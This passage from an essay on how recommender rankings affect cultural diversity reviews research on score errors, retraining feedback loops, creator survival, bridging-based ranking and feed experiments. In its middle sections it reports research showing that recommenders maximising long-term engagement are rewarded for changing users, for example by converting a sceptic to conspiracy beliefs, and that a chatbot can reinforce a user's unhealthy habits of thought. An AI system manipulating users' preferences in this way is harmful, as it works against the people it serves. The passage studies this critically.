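Later theory shows how little users may lose from a shared ranking. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025), in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, write the value of an item to a user as

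u = (1 − ρ)q + ρφ

where q is the item's quality for everyone, φ is its fit with that user, and ρ is the weight of personal fit. If q and φ vary equally and there are many items, a perfect ranking by q alone achieves this share of the benefit of perfect personalisation:

(1 − ρ)/√((1 − ρ)² + ρ²)

The share is 97% when ρ is 0.2, 71% when it is 0.5 and 24% when it is 0.8. When tastes are fairly alike, one ranking therefore gives people nearly all the benefit that personalisation could. But in this model it also sends every user to the same item, which eliminates variety between people. Because the average user loses very little, a platform that measured only average benefit would see little sign of a problem.

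Making the scores personal can restore much of the variety between listeners, but it may only reduce the imbalance between traditions. In the example of the two traditions, suppose each song's score also has a personal part, which varies at random between listeners and has the same standard deviation as the common part. Most of the songs in one listener's top 1% will then be missing from another's, but the higher-scoring tradition will still take 72% of the places, down from 80%. Personal scores would reduce the imbalance further if the system could tell which listeners love the lower-scoring tradition.

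A recommender needs data to estimate a work's value to a viewer, and works with small audiences produce little. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day experiment with 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. One group kept the original recommender, while the other received improvements as Netflix released them. Netflix designed these to increase engagement, not to spread viewing more widely. But the Herfindahl index, which measures concentration across titles, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays, and viewing hours rose by 0.37%. The shift was mostly from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, while the least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. The researchers think the recommender falls back on popular titles when it has too little data on the others. These results come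 from Netflix's own researchers and concern titles, not cultures. If the explanation is right, though, better personalisation will help a mid-sized culture well before it helps a very small one.

### Errors in the score

An item can score highly because it is good or because the rater was too generous, and the very highest scores usually owe something to both. Arbuzov gives the average overestimate for the top-scoring of N items as

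√(V(1 − λ)) × m

where V is the variance of the errors, λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality, and m is the average highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. If quality and error both have a variance of 1, λ is 0.5. The score then overstates the top item of ten by 1.1 on average and the top item of a thousand by 2.3, which is half of that item's lead over the average.

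A value score can favour some cultures over others when its errors follow cultural lines. Random errors favour no culture, and they even soften an average difference between two traditions, because they make selection partly a matter of chance. Averaging the scores of more raters removes only the errors that differ from rater to rater. In Arbuzov's example, twelve raters whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent raters would. Raters from one culture are likely to share its tastes, so averaging their scores tends to leave a cultural preference in place.

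One tradition may also be harder to judge. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) considers two groups of equal quality whose estimates are right on average but less precise for one group. Picking the highest estimates favours the less precisely measured group whenever fewer than half the candidates are selected. Suppose that true quality has the same average and a standard deviation of 1 in both traditions, while the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for one and 1 for the other. The less precisely measured tradition then makes up 63% of the top tenth and about 82% of the top hundredth. A 0.5 gap in averages would produce a roughly similar imbalance.

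Statisticians correct for this by pulling uncertain estimates towards the average, and a model trained to predict average ratings tends to do the same. In this example, the correction exactly reverses the imbalance, and the precisely measured tradition takes 63% and 82%. A value model trained mostly on one culture's works may therefore pass over works from other cultures because its estimates of their value are less certain, even if it is not biased against them.

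Emelianov and colleagues also prove that selecting from the two groups at equal rates gives higher average quality than picking the highest raw estimates. This quota therefore involves none of the loss of quality that people usually assume fairness requires. But the proof assumes that the groups are equally good on average, which is what is in dispute when one tradition scores lower.

The harm also depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If errors follow a normal distribution, the link between score and quality weakens only slowly as selection gets stricter. If huge errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, the link can reverse among the top-scoring items, so that stricter selection brings in worse ones. Even when score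 and quality have a correlation of 0.9, this can start once the system keeps fewer than about half the items. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allowed errors to depend on quality and still found an example of severe over-selection when huge errors were common. Designers would therefore need to know about a value model's worst errors, because its typical accuracy is a poor guide to what it will rank first.

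### The comparison with engagement-based ranking

Most of this argument also applies to engagement-based ranking, which scores each item separately by predicted clicks. Feeds show only the top-scoring items, and the predictions contain errors. In the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, recommenders trained on past behaviour also made users more alike, though by no more than about 15% on Last.fm.

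Whether a value score reduces cultural diversity therefore depends on what it replaces. If predicted clicks favour the higher-scoring tradition by 0.8 standard deviations, that tradition makes up about 90% of the top 1% of items, and switching to a value score that favours it by 0.5 lowers its share to 80%. If predicted clicks favour neither tradition, the same switch raises its share from 50% to 80%. An auditor would have to measure the gap between the traditions on both scores, using the same items, to find out which case applies.

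Variety between users' feeds is more clearly at risk. Click predictions differ from user to user. The more weight a platform shifts from these predictions to a value score that is the same for everyone, the more alike its users' feeds are likely to become, even if the balance between traditions improves.

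## How narrowing builds up over time, and when long-term aims prevent it

A recommender learns from responses to its own recommendations. People respond to the items it shows them, engineers retrain the model on those responses, and creators decide what to make next based on what found an audience. The retrained model then ranks the new works. A small advantage for one kind of work can grow each time this cycle repeats, even if nobody changes the ranking rule. Whether it grows depends largely on what the model infers from the responses and on whether the platform considers the future supply of works as well as its current recommendations.

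### Retraining on the system's own effects

A person may play a song because they like it or because it came first in the list, and the log of plays looks the same either way. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates what happens when a system ignores this ambiguity. Its simulated users multiply each item's appeal by n^(−0.8), where n is the item's place in the list, and choose the item with the highest result. A song in tenth place has to appeal to a user about 6.3 times as much as the song in first place to be chosen over it. If engineers treat every play as evidence of taste, the retrained model overestimates the first song's appeal and ranks it highly again.

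The simulated platform had 100 users and gained ten new items at each step. Chaney and her co-authors tested four ordinary recommenders, which relied on overall popularity, item attributes, past behaviour and social connections. They compared these with random recommendations and with an ideal system based on every item's true worth to every user. For each user, they measured the overlap in choices with the most similar user, then subtracted the overlap that the ideal system produced, because people with similar tastes ought to choose some of the same things.

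When the researchers trained the recommenders once, halfway through a 100-step run, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained at every step after the first ten, overlap under all four ordinary recommenders rose above the ideal level and kept rising, without a matching gain in the value users got from their choices. Users who did worst relative to the ideal also tended to overlap most with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people whose tastes the model represents poorly may be harmed more.

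Users' tastes don't change in this simulation. The extra overlap comes from misreading the data, so better statistics should reduce it. In a preliminary trial, reweighting the data to correct for the system's influence on users raised the value they got and lowered the overlap. The simulation is very simple, though. Each item has a fixed value to each user, so a fifth similar song is worth as much as the first.

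In a later simulation of the same kind, which started from real purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers, the effect depended on the algorithm. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), whose team went on to study the diversity paradox, reported this in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. They retrained each recommender every month for 24 months, using the latest four months of data. When simulated customers didn't buy from the recommended list, they chose from a mix of popular, previously bought and unfamiliar products.

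When customers bought only recommended products, a system called LightGCN raised the average overlap between their purchases by 110% compared with no recommendations, while another, NeuMF, lowered it by 33%. When recommendations guided 80% of purchases, overlap rose steadily over the 24 months under LightGCN but stayed flat under NeuMF. LightGCN had ended up recommending only the 20 most popular products, so each month's sales kept those products on the next month's list.

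NeuMF was also the most accurate of the systems at predicting purchases, but the other results don't suggest that better prediction solves the problem. The second most accurate system increased overlap, while the least accurate of the personalised ones slightly reduced it. NeuMF raised sales of niche products, but only to customers who already bought them. The variety of light buyers' purchases hardly changed under either NeuMF or LightGCN, probably because the systems had too little data about these customers.

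These "products" are 1,561 categories, such as vitamins, and are much broader than a single song or film. Barlacchi and colleagues kept the same monthly retraining schedule throughout the 2025 study, so they could not tell how much of the effect came from frequent retraining.

### A value score that stays the same while people change

If engineers never retrain a value model on clicks, a work's position in the list can't raise its value score. But most platforms combine value scores with predicted engagement, and they still train those predictions on user behavior that the ranking influenced.

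Creators also still adapt to what the ranking rewards. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes creators moving towards formats and topics that have drawn high engagement. Any score that decides who gets an audience should create the same kind of incentive, and a score that never changes gives creators a steadier target. If a platform always promotes calm, informative videos, a larger share of uploads will probably be calm and informative, including uploads from traditions whose best work is neither.

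The other difficulty is that people's tastes and moral views change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what an AI system should aim for when this happens. The system could learn a person's preferences at the start and judge everything afterwards by them. They argue that this can cause "reward lock-in", in which the system favours the person's initial preferences and hinders later changes of mind. In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user who endorses some unhealthy habits of thought, and then encourages those habits, although the user might have come to question them.

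A fixed value model has a similar effect on a whole population, except that the starting point is the designers' first criteria rather than one person's first preferences. A value model written in Britain in 1950 would probably have marked down novels about love between men. Later readers would have found fewer such novels on the platform, and fewer writers would have had a reason to write them. AI systems can reinforce the values that prevail when developers build them, and so perpetuate moral mistakes, according to *ProgressGym* (2024), a framework for training and testing AI systems on historical changes in morality. The project used nine centuries of text to build 18 language models that represent earlier periods, then set three tasks: following values as they change, predicting the next change, and managing the mutual influence of people and AI. Standard methods for aligning AI can't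 attempt these tasks because they have no way of representing time. The project offers simple baseline methods, but predicting moral progress is much harder than recording moral change.

### Whether updating from behaviour helps

Continually updating the value model from what people do works badly as a remedy when a filter removes items, because nobody can respond to them. Suppose 10% of users liked a genre when the platform began filtering it out, and 60% would like it now. The change would not appear in the logs. The platform could detect it by showing a few of the rejected works anyway. If it set aside 0.5% of 10,000 weekly viewings for them, it would get 50 responses a week, easily enough to distinguish 10% approval from 60%.

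Learning from behaviour can also reward a system for changing the user. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a user called Bob, who at first values seeing conspiracy theories at −100. The first exposure makes him a believer, and he values each later one at +100. A system that maximises the total of these values, each measured at the time of exposure, loses 100 on the first exposure, breaks even after the second and is ahead after the third. Over any period longer than two steps, converting him is therefore its best strategy. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders which use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have this kind of objective.

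Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him if he started as a sceptic, but it would feed him conspiracy theories indefinitely if he started as a believer. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either rewards influence the user may not want or is so restrictive that in many situations the system could do nothing. They are still fairly hopeful, noting that people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

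For cultural ranking, this suggests that the source of the data used to update a ranking matters more than how often the ranking is updated. Clicks on the platform's own lists are weak evidence that a community's values have changed, since the lists may have caused the clicks. Judgments from people the ranking has not yet influenced would be better evidence, and a platform could collect them by giving a random group of users an unranked feed.

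### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim about narrowing over time. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, they propose that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from the next round of data. They use "lock-in" to mean that a set of ideas becomes and stays dominant while the alternatives fade. They expect chatbots to make whole populations more alike, because chatbots learn mostly from all their users together, whereas recommenders usually tailor their output to each person. A fixed value model resembles a chatbot here because it applies the same standard to everyone.

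Their mathematical model has N − 1 people and one chatbot. Each person repeatedly makes a noisy measurement of some unknown quantity and also consults the chatbot, which bases its answer on what the people believe. The weight that the chatbot gives to each person's belief is λ₁, and the weight that each person gives to the chatbot's answer is λ₂. A weight of 1 means that they trust the other's belief as much as their own evidence. People report beliefs that already include the chatbot's earlier answers, but the chatbot treats the reports as new evidence, so it counts the same evidence again and again. The confidence in those beliefs grows without limit relative to the evidence if

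(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

because one unit of a person's confidence returns, after a full trip through the chatbot and everyone who consults it, multiplied by the quantity on the left. Above this threshold, the group is certain to end up confident in a wrong answer, since the random errors in the earliest measurements gain weight faster than new measurements can correct them. At or below the threshold, the group reaches the truth. With 100 people, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough for lock-in.

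The threshold is so low because the chatbot adds up everyone's confidence. If it averaged that confidence instead, each person's weight would be 1/(N − 1), and the left-hand side would reduce to λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the chatbot more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues warn that the condition doesn't hold automatically in large groups, because people tend to give less weight to each member as a group grows. They also mention forces that the model leaves out, such as fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire without learning from people.

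Qiu and colleagues then used a language model to simulate 100 people discussing a controversial question with a trusted authority. The same model simulated the authority, which formed its view by reading theirs. On all four topics, opinions that were initially spread across the range ended up near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language. But some convergence was likely in any case, because the instructions told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and one model wrote everyone's opinions.

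The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages in WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models through a free website. Over time, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the researchers' main measure, the trend turned suddenly downward at all three points they could test where a new version of a model replaced an old one. At one of the three, however, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall, and another showed a rise. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures declined after new versions, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

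Later work gives further reason for caution about the data. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a larger release of WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat had an unusually large share of expert users and many automated, templated requests. Individual Copilot users' habits hardly changed over six months. Their sentences, for example, grew 6–10% longer, while the change across the whole population was about three times as large, mainly because newer users behaved differently from earlier ones. A fall in the variety of messages across all users could therefore result from the arrival of different users, even if nobody's ideas had narrowed.

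Hicke and Tomlinson did not test the lock-in hypothesis, and they measured kinds of task and styles of writing rather than moral concepts. Qiu and colleagues had also removed many of the automated requests, and their analysis of heavy users accounted for differences between people, but most of the results in that analysis were not significant. The mathematics describes a real danger for any system that treats its own influence as independent evidence, but nobody has yet shown that this error has narrowed the values of a real population.

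### Keeping a small creator going

Most of the long-term effects described so far reduce variety. But a platform that looks ahead can also protect variety, because it can take into account what users lose when a creator gives up.

Suppose a platform has 100 viewings a week to share between a mainstream creator and a niche creator, who will close down with fewer than 20 viewings. Each viewing is by a different person. Twelve fans value the niche show at 1.0 and the mainstream one at 0.3. The other 88 people value them at 0.7 and 0.8. The platform could follow any of three rules:

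| Rule | Niche viewings in week 1 | Total value in week 1 | Total value in later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each person the show they value more | 12 | 82.4 | 74.0 |
| The same, but send eight extra people to the niche show | 20 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Give everyone the show with the higher average value | 0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |

The first rule is the best for a single week. But 12 viewings are too few to keep the niche creator going, so the fans end up having to watch something they value at 0.3. Under the second rule, eight people lose 0.1 each, or 0.8 a week in total, but the fans avoid a loss of 8.4. Its total value is higher by the end of the second week. It also leaves 20% of attention with the niche creator, while the first rule eventually leaves none.

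The third rule represents the simplest fixed value model, which gives each show one score. The mainstream show averages 0.740 and the niche show 0.736, so the platform sends all 100 people to the mainstream show and the niche creator closes at once. Personal scores delay the closure by a week, but only the rule that looks ahead prevents it.

*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea into a general method. In its model, each creator leaves the platform if their engagement falls below a minimum level. An ordinary recommender sends each user to the best available match. The paper's method instead looks for the assignment of users to creators that gives users the most total value while ensuring that every creator it recommends gets enough engagement to stay.

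Their simplest example has six users and three creators, each of whom needs at least two users to stay. The value of a match is 2 minus the distance between user and creator on a line of possible tastes. Ordinary matching gives the third creator only one user, so that creator leaves, and the total value settles at 8 + 2ε, where ε is very small. The far-sighted assignment moves one user from the second creator to the third, then moves one from the first creator to the second so that the second still has enough. Each of the two moved users loses only 2ε in value, all three creators stay, and the total stays at 10 − 2ε.

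In larger simulations with invented data, Mladenov and his co-authors concentrated most users around popular topics and gave niche topics smaller, more loyal audiences. Ordinary matching left an average of 34.4 creators active, and the far-sighted method left 42.0. It also raised average user welfare from −5.68 to −3.40, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. When users were spread evenly over topics, the difference was smaller, with 43.8 creators active under ordinary matching and 48.0 under the far-sighted method. The method also kept more creators active in simulations based on film ratings and on Twitter follow data.

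Variety rose in these simulations, although it was not part of the objective, because users benefited from the creators who stayed. It rose most when users quickly tired of seeing more of the same. When each further recommendation in a period was worth only a tenth as much as the one before, 47.2 creators survived, compared with 34.2 when all recommendations counted equally. A user who has already seen several good matches loses very little if the next one is slightly worse, so the platform can use more viewings to support small creators.

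Mladenov and colleagues found that other users' gains left some of the best-served users worse off. They give an example in which total welfare rises by ε while one user loses 8ε. Their method lets a platform limit the largest individual loss by accepting lower total welfare. It assumes that the platform knows everyone's tastes and every creator's minimum. It also assumes that creators never change what they make, no new creators arrive, and users' interests stay the same.

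Short-sighted recommendation can be the best policy. *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (Kiyohara, Yao and Dean, 2025) studies platforms where viewers and creators join or leave depending on how well the system serves them. It finds that short-sighted recommendation is guaranteed to be best only when the effects of viewer and creator numbers are linear and the same for every group of creators. The effects are not linear for a niche creator who needs 20 viewings, because the twentieth viewing matters far more than the nineteenth or the twenty-first.

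### Minimum audiences

A platform could also guarantee every creator a minimum audience, which is simpler than calculating the best assignment. De Pasquale and her co-authors test this with three groups of 100, 100 and 10 users. One creator suits both large groups, another mainly suits the small group, and a third suits nobody. Creators are likely to leave if they get less than 10% of recommendations. When every user gets their best match, the second creator gets 10 of the 210 recommendations, or 4.8%, and probably leaves. The small group then gets content worth 0.2 to each member instead of 0.9.

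An equal minimum for every creator keeps the second one, but it also forces people to watch the third. De Pasquale and colleagues therefore suggest adjusting the minimum to each creator's total value to users, which keeps the second creator and gives the third only a low minimum. They add that the third might still be worth keeping, for example if no other creator represented a certain viewpoint.

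On total welfare alone, keeping the second creator is barely worthwhile in this example. If exactly 10% of recommendations were enough, the creator would need 11 more viewers. The viewers who would lose least from being moved would lose 0.5 each, or 5.5 in total, while the small group would gain 7. If the platform had to provide 12% to be safe, the loss would rise to 7.6 and exceed the gain. The case for keeping the creator would then depend on how badly off the small group would otherwise be.

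A platform can set a weekly target instead of providing the minimum in every list or every day. It then adds a bonus to a creator's score in proportion to how far the creator is behind schedule. In the example of the niche show, a creator who needs 20 viewings in seven days should have about 8.6 after three. If the show has had only five, its score gets a bonus, which disappears once the show is back on schedule. The platform can then send extra viewers to the niche show when they lose least by watching it.

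### What Facebook learned about creators

Facebook put a version of this reasoning into its feed. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) begins with two viewers and two creators over two periods. The first creator has the better post but will not post again whatever happens. The second will post again if at least one viewer responds. Suppose the posts are worth 0.8 and 0.5 to each viewer, and the future counts for 90% as much as the present. Showing both viewers the better post yields 1.6 and leaves nothing for the second period. Showing each viewer a different post yields 1.3 now and 0.9 later, or 2.2 in all. One viewer's response gives both viewers a post in the second period, a benefit that a system considering each user separately would miss.

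To find out which creators respond to encouragement, Facebook chose 2% of them at random and showed their posts to more of their followers. Compared with a similar group, these creators received 26% more likes and 9% more comments but posted only 0.19% more. The researchers then trained one model to predict how much a creator would post with the boost, another to predict it without, and a third to predict the difference from facts about the creator, such as audience size. When they divided creators by the most informative of these facts, one group posted about 1.5% more and the other about 0.1% more, though the first figure is uncertain by more than a percentage point either way. Facebook used the resulting scores in its feed ranking.

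The average response is very small, which casts doubt on whether the sharp minimum audiences in the theoretical models describe ordinary Facebook creators, many of whom post for reasons that have little to do with likes. However, the experiment increased creators' audiences, while the theory concerns audiences that become too small. Someone who would have stopped posting after a 50% fall in likes might respond little to a 26% increase. Lada and colleagues also measured how often people posted over what seems to have been a short period, whereas a musician or film-maker may take several years to decide whether to continue.

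Facebook's score is also a poor measure of cultural diversity. It rewards creators who post more when encouraged, whatever they post. A popular comedian who responds strongly to likes would get a boost in distribution, while someone who keeps a small language's only channel going out of duty would get no boost. If that person later quit from exhaustion, a model trained on short-term responses would probably not have predicted it.

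### When welfare favours closure

Maximising long-term welfare protects a niche only if enough people value it enough. Suppose the niche show in the earlier example has two fans instead of twelve, and the other 98 people prefer the mainstream show as before. Keeping it open now requires 18 extra viewers and yields 78.6 a week. Letting it close yields 79.0, so a platform that maximises welfare lets it close. The general condition for saving a show with f fans is

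0.7f > 0.1(20 − f)

which means that three fans are enough and two are not. If the show is the only one in a dying language, the calculation takes no account of that unless somebody adds it to the value of a viewing.

With three fans, the decision also depends on accurate estimates. Saving the show yields 78.9 and letting it close yields 78.5, but if the platform estimates that the fans value the show at 0.85 instead of 1.0, it will mistakenly let it close. This error is quite likely, because models tend to pull estimates based on so little data towards the average.

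The case is more troubling if tastes can change. Mladenov and colleagues assume fixed interests, so in their model the only way to serve the fans is to keep their creator. Suppose that several months without the niche show would lead its twelve fans to value the mainstream one at 1.0. Everyone would then watch the mainstream show, and total value would be 82.4 a week, compared with 81.6 for keeping the niche show. A system that maximized total value over a long enough period would let the niche show close and wait for its fans' tastes to change, and by the fans' later judgment it would have been right. Planning further ahead gives a platform a reason to keep creators, but also a reason to change users, as with Bob. To protect the niche show, the platform would have to count the fans' present tastes or value the show's survival for its own sake.

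## Ranking for content that opposing groups both approve of

A ranking system that counts approval can favour one group's tastes or beliefs because the group is large. Bridging-based ranking guards against this by requiring approval from opposing groups. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes the wider goal as mutual understanding and trust across divides. Most of the research concerns political posts in the United States. The method also matters for other kinds of culture, because works made for a small audience may never get the broad approval it rewards.

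### The lowest approval rate

The simplest method is to find out what share of each group approves of an item and score the item by the lowest share. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, write the score of item s as

a_min(s) = the smallest a(s, G) among all groups G

where a(s, G) is the proportion of group G that approves of s. An item that pleases 95% of one group and 30% of another scores 30%, and loses to an item that pleases 55% of each. The size of the groups makes no difference.

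Konya and colleagues used this method in 2024 with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Participants wrote statements and voted on a sample of one another's, and software estimated the votes they had not cast. A language model then condensed the highest-scoring statements into a short list for a final vote. Every statement on the list won at least 84% agreement on every side, and five demands to world leaders won at least 90%. All three groups ranked the same demand first, an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. However, all the participants already worked for peace, so the results are weak evidence of what most Israelis and Palestinians would accept.

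The organisers first had to decide which groups to count as opposing sides. Counting only Israelis and Palestinians could have marginalised Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either group. The organisers made them a third group, which gave them as much influence over the scores as each of the other two, no matter how few of them took part.

However, Konya and colleagues warn that if designers also divide people by age, gender and religiosity, a statement that bridges the main divide can fail because of one subgroup's low approval, which may be a prediction error. Suppose 60% of every group approves of an item, and the platform asks 20 people from each. The lowest measured rate will average about 54% with two groups and about 43% with ten, although the groups don't disagree at all. To reduce this risk, Konya and colleagues also accepted statements that did well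 under a second method, borrowed from X.

### Community Notes

Community Notes lets volunteers on X write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's corrections as helpful or unhelpful. The public sees a note only if its score passes a threshold. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original system, which Twitter built under that name. Nobody tells the system which raters are on the left or the right. It infers their viewpoints from their ratings, by predicting user u's rating of note n as

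r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient the user is. The user's viewpoint, fᵤ, and the note's, fₙ, are positions on a single line, so their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, iₙ, is the helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency do not explain, and the system uses it as the note's score.

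In a simplified example that leaves out μ and iᵤ, each rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. Note P gets helpful ratings from 90% of the +1 raters and 10% of the −1 raters, while note Q gets them from 60% of each group. The model fits P with a score of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0.4, since 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. It fits Q with a score of 0.6 and a viewpoint of 0. If four-fifths of the raters are +1, P has the higher plain average, 74% to 60%, but Q still has the higher score.

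When Twitter fitted the model, it penalised large values of μ, iᵤ and iₙ five times as heavily as large viewpoint terms. Ratings are therefore attributed to viewpoint where possible, and a note needs helpful ratings from across the range of viewpoints to score well. Ranking by this score can still differ from ranking by the lowest approval rate on either side. In the simplified version, a note that pleases all of one side and 40% of the other scores 0.7 and ranks above Q, although Q's lowest approval rate is higher.

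The method works fairly well for choosing corrections. In one survey of Twitter users, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. The figure was 22% for notes chosen by Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful. Republicans found the model's choices about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats about three. In a separate test on the live platform, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts they were attached to.

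Peng and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Rescuing Counterspeech*, explain why requiring approval from both sides suits notes meant to correct false claims. A note probably doesn't correct a false claim if only people inclined to believe the claim approve of it, and it won't persuade those people if only sceptics approve. They add that notes may appear too late to stop a claim's early spread because the system needs so many votes.

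### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest test of related ideas in ordinary feeds took place around the 2024 US presidential election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recruited Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension. When a participant opened a feed, the extension sent roughly the first 50 posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the feed appeared. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people either to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, and the experiment ran for six months. Three of the alternatives came from a competition judged by academics, and the researchers chose the other two:

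- Uprank Bridging reordered posts and comments by the average of six qualities that Google classifiers look for, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same but subtracted points for insults, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar qualities.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with posts that contradicted party stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
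- Diverse Approval replaced posts on political and social issues with others that a language model expected both parties to value.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, choosing topics close to what the user had already been shown.

Only Diverse Approval is bridging-based ranking in the strict sense, and it used the language model's predictions instead of votes. The model rated each post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find it, and again for an average Democrat. A post needed at least 3 on both ratings, and its score was the lower of the two. The researchers did not systematically validate these ratings.

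The table gives the effects compared with the usual ranking. The polarisation index combines how warmly people feel towards each party's voters and how comfortable they are with having friends from each. The experience index covers meaningful connections, useful learning, and content that affected people badly or seemed bad for the world. Both indices are in standard deviations, and a lower experience score means a worse experience. The other columns give minutes a day, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

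| Algorithm | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
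| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Polarisation fell slightly overall. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. This result on its own is significant only at the 10% level. The gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth. General trust in other people also rose a little. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other party, well-being or knowledge of the news. The differences between the five algorithms are too small to show which one reduces polarisation most.

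Stray and colleagues conclude that bridging content need not conflict with a platform's interest in engagement, because time on X rose. But participants used X for only about three minutes a day on the monitored browsers, and Diverse Approval cut that by half a minute, or about 17%. The average effects on time reported for all five algorithms probably describe the two Uprank algorithms more than all five. On each platform, the reported average matches a separate estimate for those two alone to within 0.001 minutes, whereas the five separate effects on X average only 0.13 minutes.

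Users reported a worse experience mainly under Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that negative news, or posts that contradict people's beliefs, can be unpleasant. The project's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, adds that the team had little chance to test the algorithms on users beforehand.

The study did not measure variety, either within a feed or between feeds, though the paper's supplement records how much each algorithm changed the feeds. The two Uprank algorithms moved posts by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50, without adding or removing any. Diverse Approval mostly replaced posts with different ones. The researchers kept all 196 million items that participants saw, so variety could be measured later, but they had not yet analysed the text when they announced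 the results.

Diverse Approval may have reduced the variety between different users' feeds, because it drew replacement posts from one pool for all users and did not personalise the choice. It may also have increased the variety of sources each user saw, since it inserted no more than one post from each source at a time.

### Experiments that do not ask for opponents' approval

A platform can also reduce hostility without checking whether both sides approve of a post. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tried this on the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days before the 2024 election. Like Jia, Bernstein and colleagues, they used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility and anti-democratic attitudes. They then showed some participants fewer of these posts and others more.

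The researchers write on State of Digital Publishing that they moved hostile posts down the feed without removing them. Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party and had fewer negative emotions while scrolling, whichever party they supported. Stray and colleagues put the reduction in polarisation at 2.1 points on the 100-point scale, slightly more than in their own study. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that these participants also spent less time on X and liked fewer posts.

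Under this method, an unpopular opinion can keep its rank if its author expresses it without hostility, whereas bridging would lower its rank even if the author were polite.

William Brady and colleagues limited the influence of particular accounts instead. They gave 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds, one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and the third reduced the reach of politically extreme users, whom engagement-based ranking tends to promote. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from Brady's university, reports that after the election the engagement-based feed showed 57.3% more political posts than the chronological one. People with the third feed saw fewer toxic and political posts than those with the engagement-based feed, and enjoyed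 Bluesky more.

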